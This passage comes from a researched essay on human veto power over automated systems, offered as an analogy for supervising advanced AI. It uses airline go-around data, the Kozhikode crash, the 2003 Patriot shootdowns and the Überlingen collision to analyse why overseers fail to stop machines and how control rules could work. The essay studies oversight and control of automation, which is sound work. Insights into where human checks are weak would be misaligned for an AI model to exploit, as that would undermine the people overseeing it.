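An institution could copy much of this for AI, including the numerical trigger, the single fallback and the promise not to punish. Engineers could improve on it, because they can build a machine that always stops when told to, whereas a captain may refuse. But a copilot has trained on the same aircraft as the captain and can follow what he is doing. Someone supervising a far more capable AI system may not understand its actions nearly as well.

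### How rarely crews go around

The Flight Safety Foundation set up a project in 2011 to find out why crews so often land from unstable approaches. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports the results. The project surveyed 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers, reviewed investigation reports on 64 go-arounds, and examined data from almost 500,000 flights.

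About 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a figure the project and many others cite. The project relied on earlier industry studies, mostly from 2011 to 2013, rather than measuring the rate itself. Those studies found that 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that 95% to 97% of the crews flying them landed anyway. Airlines that track their own go-around rates told the project off the record that the rates were 3% to 5%, except for a couple that reported rates close to 100%.

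The project's flight data roughly support the claim that crews rarely use the veto. Crews went around on 0.29% of approaches, or about 290 in 100,000. Between 3,500 and 4,000 of those 100,000 approaches would have been unstable. Even if every go-around had followed an unstable approach, which is unlikely because crews also go around for weather and on controllers' orders, crews would have gone around on at most about 8% of unstable approaches. The comparison is loose because the flights come from different airlines and years than the earlier studies.

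The percentage depends on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around if an approach fails even one criterion, but many of their monitoring programmes report an approach only if it fails more than one. The US Federal Aviation Administration's data programme counts approaches that fail more than two. Pilots may reasonably conclude that their managers do not take the smaller deviations seriously.

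Missed vetoes far outnumber wrongful ones under the airlines' rules. In 100,000 approaches, crews land from at least 3,300 that they should have abandoned. Even if all 290 go-arounds were needless, missed vetoes would outnumber wrongful ones by more than eleven to one. Pilots who had gone around tended to disagree that it was needless, with an average score of less than 2 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 6 (agree).

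However, most of the landings that broke the rules ended safely. Pilots who described such a landing mostly agreed it had been normal, and few reported a hard touchdown or reduced control on the runway. Someone who judges vetoes only by results would therefore count far fewer missed vetoes. Under the competence principle, though, a safe landing does not excuse a careless decision to continue.

### Why crews continue

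The Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis works, surveyed the pilots online and asked them to recall the last time an approach was unstable at or below the height by which it should have been stable. About half had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one event or the other. The table gives their average scores on six-point scales.

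| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Had a gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Was able to anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Felt confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Felt tired | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Thought afterwards that the decision was wrong | 1.43 | 4.15 |

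The first three differences and the last are statistically reliable, but those in confidence, expected support and tiredness are not. Pilots who landed evidently did so because the approach did not seem dangerous, and fear of the airline's reaction had little influence. They also reported slightly more pressure from colleagues to land, and fewer than half said the crew had discussed going around.

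Blajev and Curtis conclude that these crews were less aware of the risks. The random assignment gives this only limited support, because it made the pilots in the two groups similar but not the approaches they described. Those who recalled a go-around more often reported wind shear (20% against 13%), poor sight of the runway (19% against 10%) and a runway contaminated by water or ice (12% against 6%). Some of them may have judged the risk to be higher because their approaches were in fact riskier. Pilots may also have remembered the approach in a way that fit their decision, since a pilot who lands safely has reason to remember it as manageable.

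Many pilots also disagreed with the rules. When the researchers asked for their personal limits, pilots said the aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, and they could correct its speed and descent rate as late as about 500 feet. Pilots who think this will see a go-around at 1,000 feet as a formality.

Repeated success probably strengthens that attitude. Blajev and Curtis refer to the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a rule so often without consequence that breaking it becomes normal. Supervisors of a reliable AI system could easily fall into the same habit. If nearly every action they fail to stop turns out well, they will learn that they don't need to intervene, even if the rare exception is a disaster.

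### The crash at Kozhikode

On 7 August 2020, an Air India Express Boeing 737 ran off the end of the runway at Kozhikode in southern India. Of the 190 people on board, 21 died, including both pilots. The captain, who was flying the plane, was 59 and had almost 11,000 flying hours, while the copilot was 32 and had about 2,000.

The crew had already gone around once because they could not see the runway in the rain, and the captain's windscreen wiper had stopped during that attempt. They then approached the same runway from the other end, with a tailwind. They did not calculate the stopping distance they would need, although the airline's rules required this. The rules also allowed one more attempt after a go-around for bad weather if the captain was confident it would succeed, so the captain was still free to make the approach that ended in the crash.

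At about 500 feet the captain switched off the autopilot, and the descent rate briefly reached 1,500 feet per minute. The copilot warned him about it twice, and the captain replied that he was correcting it. An automatic system then warned twice that the aircraft was off the glide path. The approach no longer met the airline's criteria, and either pilot should have called for a go-around.

Neither did. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway at 92 feet, nearly twice the normal height, and floated above the runway. Seven seconds before touchdown the copilot said "Just check it", which is not a standard call. Three seconds before touchdown he said "Captain", in a call the investigators describe as feeble and uncomfortable. About one second before touchdown he said "Go around", and the captain did not respond. The aircraft touched down halfway along the runway. The captain braked hard but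 twice deployed the thrust reversers and stowed them again. The aircraft left the runway at about 84 knots, fell about 110 feet down a slope and broke into three pieces.

A summary of the investigation for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, names two failures as the cause. The captain continued an unstable approach and landed far down the runway despite the call, and the copilot did not take over and go around himself. Taking over would have been hard, because the captain began deploying the reversers three seconds after touchdown. That left the copilot about four seconds from his call to realise that the captain was ignoring it, take the controls and climb away.

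The copilot would have had much more time if he had called for a go-around when the descent rate first broke the limit. He had warned the captain about the problem, so he knew enough to use a veto, but he seems to have been unready to give a senior colleague an order. An investigator who later watched the airline's simulator training noted a steep authority gradient, meaning that copilots deferred heavily to captains. Someone limited to a veto needs less technical skill, but may need more nerve than an official who decides alone.

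An earlier accident shows that a prompt and repeated call can fail too. In 2007, the copilot of a Garuda Indonesia Boeing 737 called twice for a go-around during a steep, fast approach to Yogyakarta. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the ground-proximity system gave 15 alerts and warnings, but the captain was intent on landing. The aircraft overran the runway and several people died. FlightGlobal reports that Garuda's manual required the copilot to take over in such a case, and the investigators criticised him for not following the airline's procedures. In both crashes, the veto ultimately depended on a junior pilot's willingness to take the controls from his captain. A machine built to stop on command would remove this problem, but not the earlier hesitation at Kozhikode.

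### What a go-around costs

Blajev and Curtis argue that no other single decision could prevent as many accidents as the decision to go around. They estimate that it could prevent 54% of all accidents. To get this figure, they multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, about 65%, by the 83% of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented, according to a study of aircraft that ran off runways. Runway excursions make up only about a third of all accidents, so the 83% may not apply to the rest, though Blajev and Curtis also cite an analysis that puts the preventable share of all approach and landing accidents at more than 80%. Their estimate also leaves out any accidents that additional go-arounds would cause.

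Those could be numerous, because a go-around is difficult and pilots rarely fly one. A short-haul pilot flies one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot flies one every two or three years. The crew must add power, raise the nose, retract the flaps and wheels in order, and follow a new route, sometimes while a controller changes the instructions. By crews' own reports, about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The true share may be lower if crews are more likely to report go-arounds that go badly.

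The project's review of 64 go-arounds from 2000 to 2012 classed 18 as high-risk, 25 as moderate-risk and 21 as carrying no particular risk. The reviewers did not choose the cases at random, so the figures help explain why go-arounds go wrong but not how often. In 34 of the 43 risky cases, the pilots mismanaged the manoeuvre, most often by failing to start the climb properly. Controllers were responsible for another eight, sometimes by letting a departing aircraft get too close. Inexperience also mattered. Where the records were complete, at least one pilot had little relevant experience in 80% of the go-arounds that killed people or destroyed the aircraft, compared with 60% of those that carried no particular risk.

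Late decisions were especially dangerous. The reviewers found a delay in deciding in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones. Waiting increases the harm a wrongful veto would do (*C* in the break-even rule), so a call that would have done little harm at 500 feet may be hazardous at 10 feet.

If crews obeyed the present rules every time, they would fly between 3,600 and 4,200 go-arounds per 100,000 approaches instead of 290. Crews would get better at go-arounds with practice and might take more care to stabilize their approaches in time, but the extra go-arounds would still expose many passengers to risk to correct minor deviations. The useful comparison is between the risk of an accident if the crew lands and the risk if they go around. Blajev and Curtis do not know where these risks balance, and list finding out among the Foundation's future tasks. They recommend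 that airlines drop criteria that mainly catch very low-risk approaches.

This weakens the charge that crews are incompetent in 97% of cases. Some crews are probably right to land, at least when the deviation is small and the runway is long and dry. But a crew that ignores the rule can rely only on its own judgement under time pressure, and crews in the habit of ignoring it continue dangerous approaches as well as harmless ones.

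### Whether no-blame rules, clear triggers and training help

Blajev and Curtis recommend no-blame rules, but there is little sign that these rules raise the go-around rate much by themselves. Across the groups in the pilot survey, only 3% to 7% said their company reprimands pilots for going around. If fear of punishment were the main obstacle, the go-around rate should be far above 3%. The rules may still help, because pilots who expected punishment might go around even less. Between 43% and 50% said their company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach, and this share hardly differed between pilots who recalled landing and those who recalled going around.

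Clear triggers have not solved the problem either. The criteria are already numerical, and crews see the numbers on their instruments. A monitoring pilot often calls out only if something is wrong, so his silence could mean that all is well, that he has not noticed a problem or that he is afraid to mention it. Blajev and Curtis propose that he instead announce the aircraft's state at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet on every approach, and repeat the call while a fault persists. A junior pilot would then be stating a routine fact rather than challenging his captain.

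The survey offers some support for this. Among pilots who had gone around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who had landed. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a go-around usually starts with somebody proposing one. The project recommended an operational trial before the Foundation adopted its new criteria, but Blajev and Curtis report no results from such a trial.

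They would also let crews agree on limited exceptions before descending. For example, if a company requires a go-around when the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, the crew might agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway. Like Himmelreich's decision-makers, the pilots would bind themselves in advance, but to stopping the landing rather than to deferring.

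Blajev and Curtis think that automatic alerts announcing an unstable approach could be the most effective single measure, because they do not depend on a junior pilot's courage. Such systems apply fixed limits and are much simpler than modern AI. The warnings at Kozhikode and Yogyakarta show that a determined captain can ignore a machine as well as a colleague, though those systems warned mainly that the aircraft was too close to the ground or off the glide path, and did not order a go-around.

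The project recommends practising go-arounds from many heights, with realistic surprise. This should make go-arounds safer, and so reduce the risk of using a veto. It is less likely to make pilots go around more often, because pilots who landed were already as confident in their ability to go around as pilots who went around. Both pilots at Kozhikode had taken refresher courses in crew cooperation within the previous year.

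Managers could do more to enforce the rule, but few know how often their pilots break it. Those who estimated the rate for the whole industry put it at 20% on average, and those who estimated their own company's put it at 34%. More than a third of managers did not agree that they debrief every crew that breaks the policy. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set targets and follow up on each unstable landing without punishing the crew.

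More recent accident figures do not show a clear improvement. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*, a study of 195 safety reports from one airline, cites data from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, showing that unstable approaches played a part in 16% of approach and landing accidents from 2012 to 2016. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* puts the share for 2016 to 2020 at 26%. The rise does not prove that crews became worse at going around, because the share also increases if other kinds of accident become rarer, and the two analyses may have classified accidents differently.

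The best evidence that the veto can work comes from a couple of airlines that told the project their crews almost always comply. The airlines gave these figures off the record, and Blajev and Curtis do not explain how the airlines achieved them. Comparing the airlines' rules, training and monitoring before and after compliance improved, if it did, could show which of these measures persuades pilots to use the veto.

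## Patriot missiles in 2003: a veto with seconds to use it

A crew that abandons a landing can usually try again a few minutes later, but soldiers supervising an air defence system get no second attempt, because a missile they wrongly let past will probably have landed by the time they reconsider. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, although in both cases people at the controls could have prevented it. The Patriot ran on fixed rules and was much simpler than modern AI. But its operators, like someone who can only veto an AI's decisions, had to watch a fast and usually reliable machine and stop it when it erred.

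### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. The radar detects an object and follows its path, or track. A computer classifies the track, mainly by how the object flies, and shows the crew a symbol for an aircraft or a type of missile. Patriots in Iraq were there to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range missiles aimed at targets on the ground. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

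The computer also relies on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may have failed or the battery may not have the right codes.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the operator's role in firing depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot and similar systems.

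The two modes differ most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is distracted or cannot decide. Her inaction may let a real missile through if the system needs her consent to fire, or bring down a friendly aircraft if the system fires unless she vetoes.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots guard lower and more crowded airspace, where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode, which early studies had found unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The Army changed its practice to deal with ballistic missiles, because engaging one is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and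 the Army had great confidence in it afterward.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

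The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many models available worldwide, and were broad enough to match a Tornado descending towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew did not know that their aircraft was not identifying itself. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

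The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

The operating mode is less clear. The board says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, which suggests that the system needed their consent to fire. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic" and noted that operators learned to trust the software. If the crew did consent, the Tornado shootdown shows that a consent rule can fail in the same way as a veto.

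The crew could have saved the aircraft by waiting. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early, and they believed a missile was about to hit them. The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

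### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were heading back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and its command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relates the finding of US Central Command, which ran the war, that the matching reports had made operators at all three sites increasingly confident that the missile was real.

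The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order allowed the system to fire at once. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. He believes that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker to search for its target at the end of its flight, found one of the F/A-18s instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

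Central Command's version, as the Post reported it, differs in that operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch. In both versions, the command centre could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby. It might also have been able to abort the interceptors in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

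The order to make the launchers ready is hard to classify as either consent or a failed veto. Military writers usually call a person who must approve an action "in the loop" and one who can only intervene "on the loop". DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that which term applies often depends on where one draws the loop, and that the terms set no minimum standard for the person's involvement. The tactical director made the last human decision before the launch, which would put him in the loop, but he did not know he was deciding to fire.

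### What the operators lacked

In both cases, the Patriot crews had the formal authority to prevent the launch. The crew that fired on the Tornado could have held fire, and in the other case the tactical director could have kept the launchers on standby. At Kozhikode, by contrast, the copilot had to overrule a senior colleague to stop the landing.

It is harder to say whether they lacked competence. The British board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, although their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. Hawley is harsher about the Army as a whole, which he says shortened training after 1991, staffed its crews with less experienced people and taught rote drills. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever formal powers the crew have.

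In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time to override the system and little information to go on. He also notes that tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training. The crew that shot down the Tornado therefore did not know about the risk that would have given them most reason to hesitate.

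Brennan's principle also covers how people decide. The crews' method was to trust the symbol and fire early, without independently checking what it represented. That is a poor way to decide whether to kill someone, but it was the Army's method, and replacing these operators with better ones would not have changed it.

### Why a second look at the same screen adds little

Operators can veto only the engagements that the system is about to make, and errors were common among those. By Hawley's count, Patriots engaged 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft, so the system was wrong in 18% of its engagements. The Defense Science Board put the number of ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged at nine, and the number of coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign at 41,000. As a share of all those flights, the two shootdowns are an error rate of only about one in 20,000.

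Suppose an operator sees only the system's classification. Every target marked as a missile looks the same to her, so she is as likely to veto a right engagement as a wrong one. In the notation of the break-even rule, *h* equals *f*, and her vetoes help only when

*bL* > (1 − *b*)*C*.

Here *b* is the share of engagements that are wrong, *L* is the harm of shooting down an aircraft and *C* is the harm of letting a missile through. Under the same condition, the system does more harm than good by firing at all. An operator with no information of her own can therefore improve the results only if the system should be switched off. With the 2003 figures, *b* is 2/11, so the condition holds only if letting a missile through does less than two ninths of the harm of shooting down an aircraft.

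Independent information changes this. Suppose headquarters has a live record of friendly flights that identifies 90% of the friendly aircraft the system is about to engage and mislabels 1% of real missiles as friendly. If the operator vetoes every engagement with a target that headquarters calls friendly, about 95% of her vetoes will be correct. They will do more good than harm unless letting a missile through is at least 20 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

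The operators in the F/A-18 case thought they had this kind of confirmation because two batteries had reported the same missile. But Ding explains that nearby Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft could interfere with each other and produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, both reports came from the same fault. Suppose each battery has a one-in-20 chance of showing a false missile. If their errors are independent, the chance that both show one is one in 400, but if the same interference affects both, the chance may remain close to one in 20. A second person reading the same sensor, or a second sensor with the same weakness, mostly makes operators more confident without making them much more accurate.

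Extra time can substitute for some of this information. Even without a message from headquarters, the Patriot crew could probably have avoided shooting down the Tornado by waiting briefly for the computer to correct itself. But even a perfect record of friendly flights is useless if the operator cannot consult it within the minute she has.

### When holding fire costs lives

Stopping the machine does no damage in the off-switch game, but if an air defence crew wrongly holds its fire, an incoming missile may hit its target. A wrongful veto could have the same result as the failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Patriot battery did not intercept an Iraqi missile that struck an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Nobody had vetoed that engagement. Ding recounts that a timing error in the software had grown worse during long continuous operation, until the system could no longer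 track incoming missiles accurately.

The two shootdowns of 2003 killed an average of 1.5 people. If every missile let through killed 28, an operator's vetoes would have to be correct about 95% of the time (28/29.5) to save lives overall. Many missiles that get through kill nobody, so 28 is an extreme figure. If the average were three deaths, the vetoes would have to be correct 67% of the time, which is still far above the 18% that an operator would achieve by vetoing at random.

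The Patriots performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board found that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. A general reluctance to fire would have put that protection at risk.

Holding fire is sometimes safe. A Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that American forces did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they expected the missiles to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). In those cases someone could work out beforehand that holding fire would do little harm, and a veto-holder needs this kind of information about *C*.

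Missed vetoes also did harm beyond the three deaths, because a defence is less useful to the people it protects when friendly pilots have reason to attack it. Ding reports that coalition pilots feared flying near Patriots, whose radars frequently locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot responded to one of these locks by destroying the Patriot battery with a missile, though nobody died.

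### What changed afterwards

Putting launchers on standby failed within about ten days, when a Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they fired nothing, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. This outcome is therefore very weak evidence of whether the rule was a good one. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

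British commanders concentrated on giving operators better information. They recommended checking each aircraft's IFF by challenge and response after take-off, and modifying the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would show every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for better IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and links that would let air defence units share what they saw. It also wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training.

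The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to engage and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley reports that training did not become much longer and that operators still moved on before they were fully proficient. In later tests of new Patriot software, similar errors recurred, particularly when events did not follow the script. Ding thinks the reforms did not address the underlying problem, because the Army and its contractors still tended to settle the design before operators could try it and then relied on the operators to cope with its faults.

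More human control would not have been a sure remedy either. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding notes that the ship's Aegis air defence system correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. During development, an engineer had argued for an indicator showing how fast a target's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change themselves, which was hard to do in the four minutes before the captain fired.

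Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and nearly hit another. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, investigators blamed poor cohesion across the carrier group, too little joint training and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is weaker evidence about supervised missile systems. US Central Command initially attributed it to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a fighter was probably responsible for at least some of the losses.

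### Act, hand over, hold or abort

American policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that the policy has no mechanism to ensure this. If a system acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, in practice nobody authorised the action. He proposes a control outside the AI system with four possible outcomes: act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort. The system could act alone when little is at stake and the action is reversible, such as moving a sensor. A strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's explicit consent, and the system would abort if consent did not come in time.

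Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado. Handing the decision to the crew would have changed little, since they already had it and had almost no information that the computer lacked. The F/A-18 case illustrates another of Oktenli's warnings, that steps that look harmless individually can add up to serious harm. The standby setting was the kind of external control he recommends, and while in place it physically prevented a launch. It failed because the person who lifted it thought he was taking a preparatory step.

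Aborting when consent is missing works for an attack on a building, which can usually be delayed, but it works badly for missile defence, because the incoming missile keeps approaching. Hawley accepts that a large salvo would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, so he supports a high degree of automation in that situation. He would still demand expert crews who have learned from experience when to distrust the system.

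In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that people should make every lethal decision in close ground combat, where they have to judge intentions among civilians and rubble. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He cites a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but the position was the wrong one, and two Rangers were wounded. The firefight supports his view that ground combat is confusing, but it is awkward evidence for human judgement because his own judgement failed. The Patriot record also casts doubt on his optimism about airspace, because friendly aircraft made more than 4,000 flights over Iraq for every missile that Patriots engaged.

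One compromise would require human consent before firing at anything that might be a crewed aircraft, and let the system fire at ballistic missiles unless someone stops it. Because the computer's classification would decide which rule applied, this would protect aircrews only if something else could also make consent necessary, such as a track inside a safe return corridor or near the last known position of a friendly aircraft. In 2003 the computer misclassified both aircraft, so the F/A-18 would have come under the rule for ballistic missiles, and the Tornado would have counted as a missile too.

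## Collision warnings: a duty to obey with a narrow exception

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to trust its machine, and had received little training on false alarms. Airline pilots have only seconds to respond to a collision warning, but a rule requires them to obey it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule allows a constrained override, and industry guidance recommends that airlines support it with incident reports and checks of recorded flight data. The system that issues the warnings, TCAS II, follows fixed rules and is much simpler than modern AI. The case is useful because the rule is unusually strict and European radar data show how often pilots follow it.

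### How the system and the rule work

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to work out where each aircraft is heading and recalculates every second how soon that aircraft will be closest to its own. At cruising height, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before a possible collision. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre, but not do so yet.

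If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds. This is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed, but never to turn. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate by data link, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system can later strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory.

IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), which the airline body wrote with the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, sets out what pilots should do when they receive an advisory. They should start to respond within five seconds, or two and a half if the advisory strengthens or reverses. They should follow it even if air traffic control tells them otherwise, inform the controller, and file a report afterwards. A controller who knows that a crew is following an advisory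 should give that aircraft no instructions until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

Pilots may decline an advisory only if following it would jeopardise the aircraft. For instance, warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain take priority. Even then, pilots must not manoeuvre against the advisory. A pilot with good reason not to follow an advisory to climb may stay level but may not descend, so her power to override is close to a veto-only right.

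The ban on opposite manoeuvres exists because TCAS coordinates its advice to the two aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends. Suppose they are on course to meet at the same height in 35 seconds, and each crew takes five seconds to react. Climbing or descending at the usual 1,500 feet per minute then moves an aircraft about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to build up speed. If both crews obey, the aircraft pass about 1,500 feet apart, or about 750 feet if one crew stays level. If one crew does the opposite of its advice, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they may collide.

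The exception is narrow partly because the system is usually right. IATA cites an estimate that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, though it warns that the system can occasionally bring two aircraft closer together. Suppose a set of flights would have had five collisions without TCAS II and had one with it. Even if the system caused that one, it prevented all five that would otherwise have happened, so obeying was right in at least five of the six cases where it made a difference. Refusing advisories at random would be right in at most one of those six, and the break-even rule requires at least half when a mistake either way means a collision. A pilot therefore needs specific evidence against the advisory, such as a terrain warning, to refuse it.

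### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71. Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich, and both had a working TCAS II. The following times come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

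| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys within about two seconds |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the pilot obeys |
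| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the aircraft keeps descending | |

On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, then pushed them forward again after the controller repeated his order. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

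The controller had less information than TCAS and did not know he was contradicting it. TCAS did not send its advisories to air traffic control, and the Boeing's crew could not report their descent sooner because the radio channel was busy. The controller was also working alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

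The BFU found two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. But the investigators rated both crews as highly qualified and experienced. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, though they had never practised using it in a simulator or followed a real advisory.

They also had contradictory rules. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The international procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, while another international text said they must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. American and German guidance and the Boeing operator's manual sometimes let pilots disregard an advisory if they had clearly identified the other aircraft by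 sight. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently.

Under Brennan's principle, the fault lay more in how the Tupolev's crew decided than in who they were. The pilots were experienced, but they gave the final say to a controller who did not know what either TCAS had advised, and their rules did not clearly forbid this. TCAS was also flawed, because the version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory but told the Tupolev to climb until the collision.

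Four months later, EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) reminded pilots to follow resolution advisories, to notify the controller as soon as possible and not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Current guidance also states explicitly that the resolution advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions. It makes no general exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft, and warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one TCAS is reacting to.

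### What European radar shows

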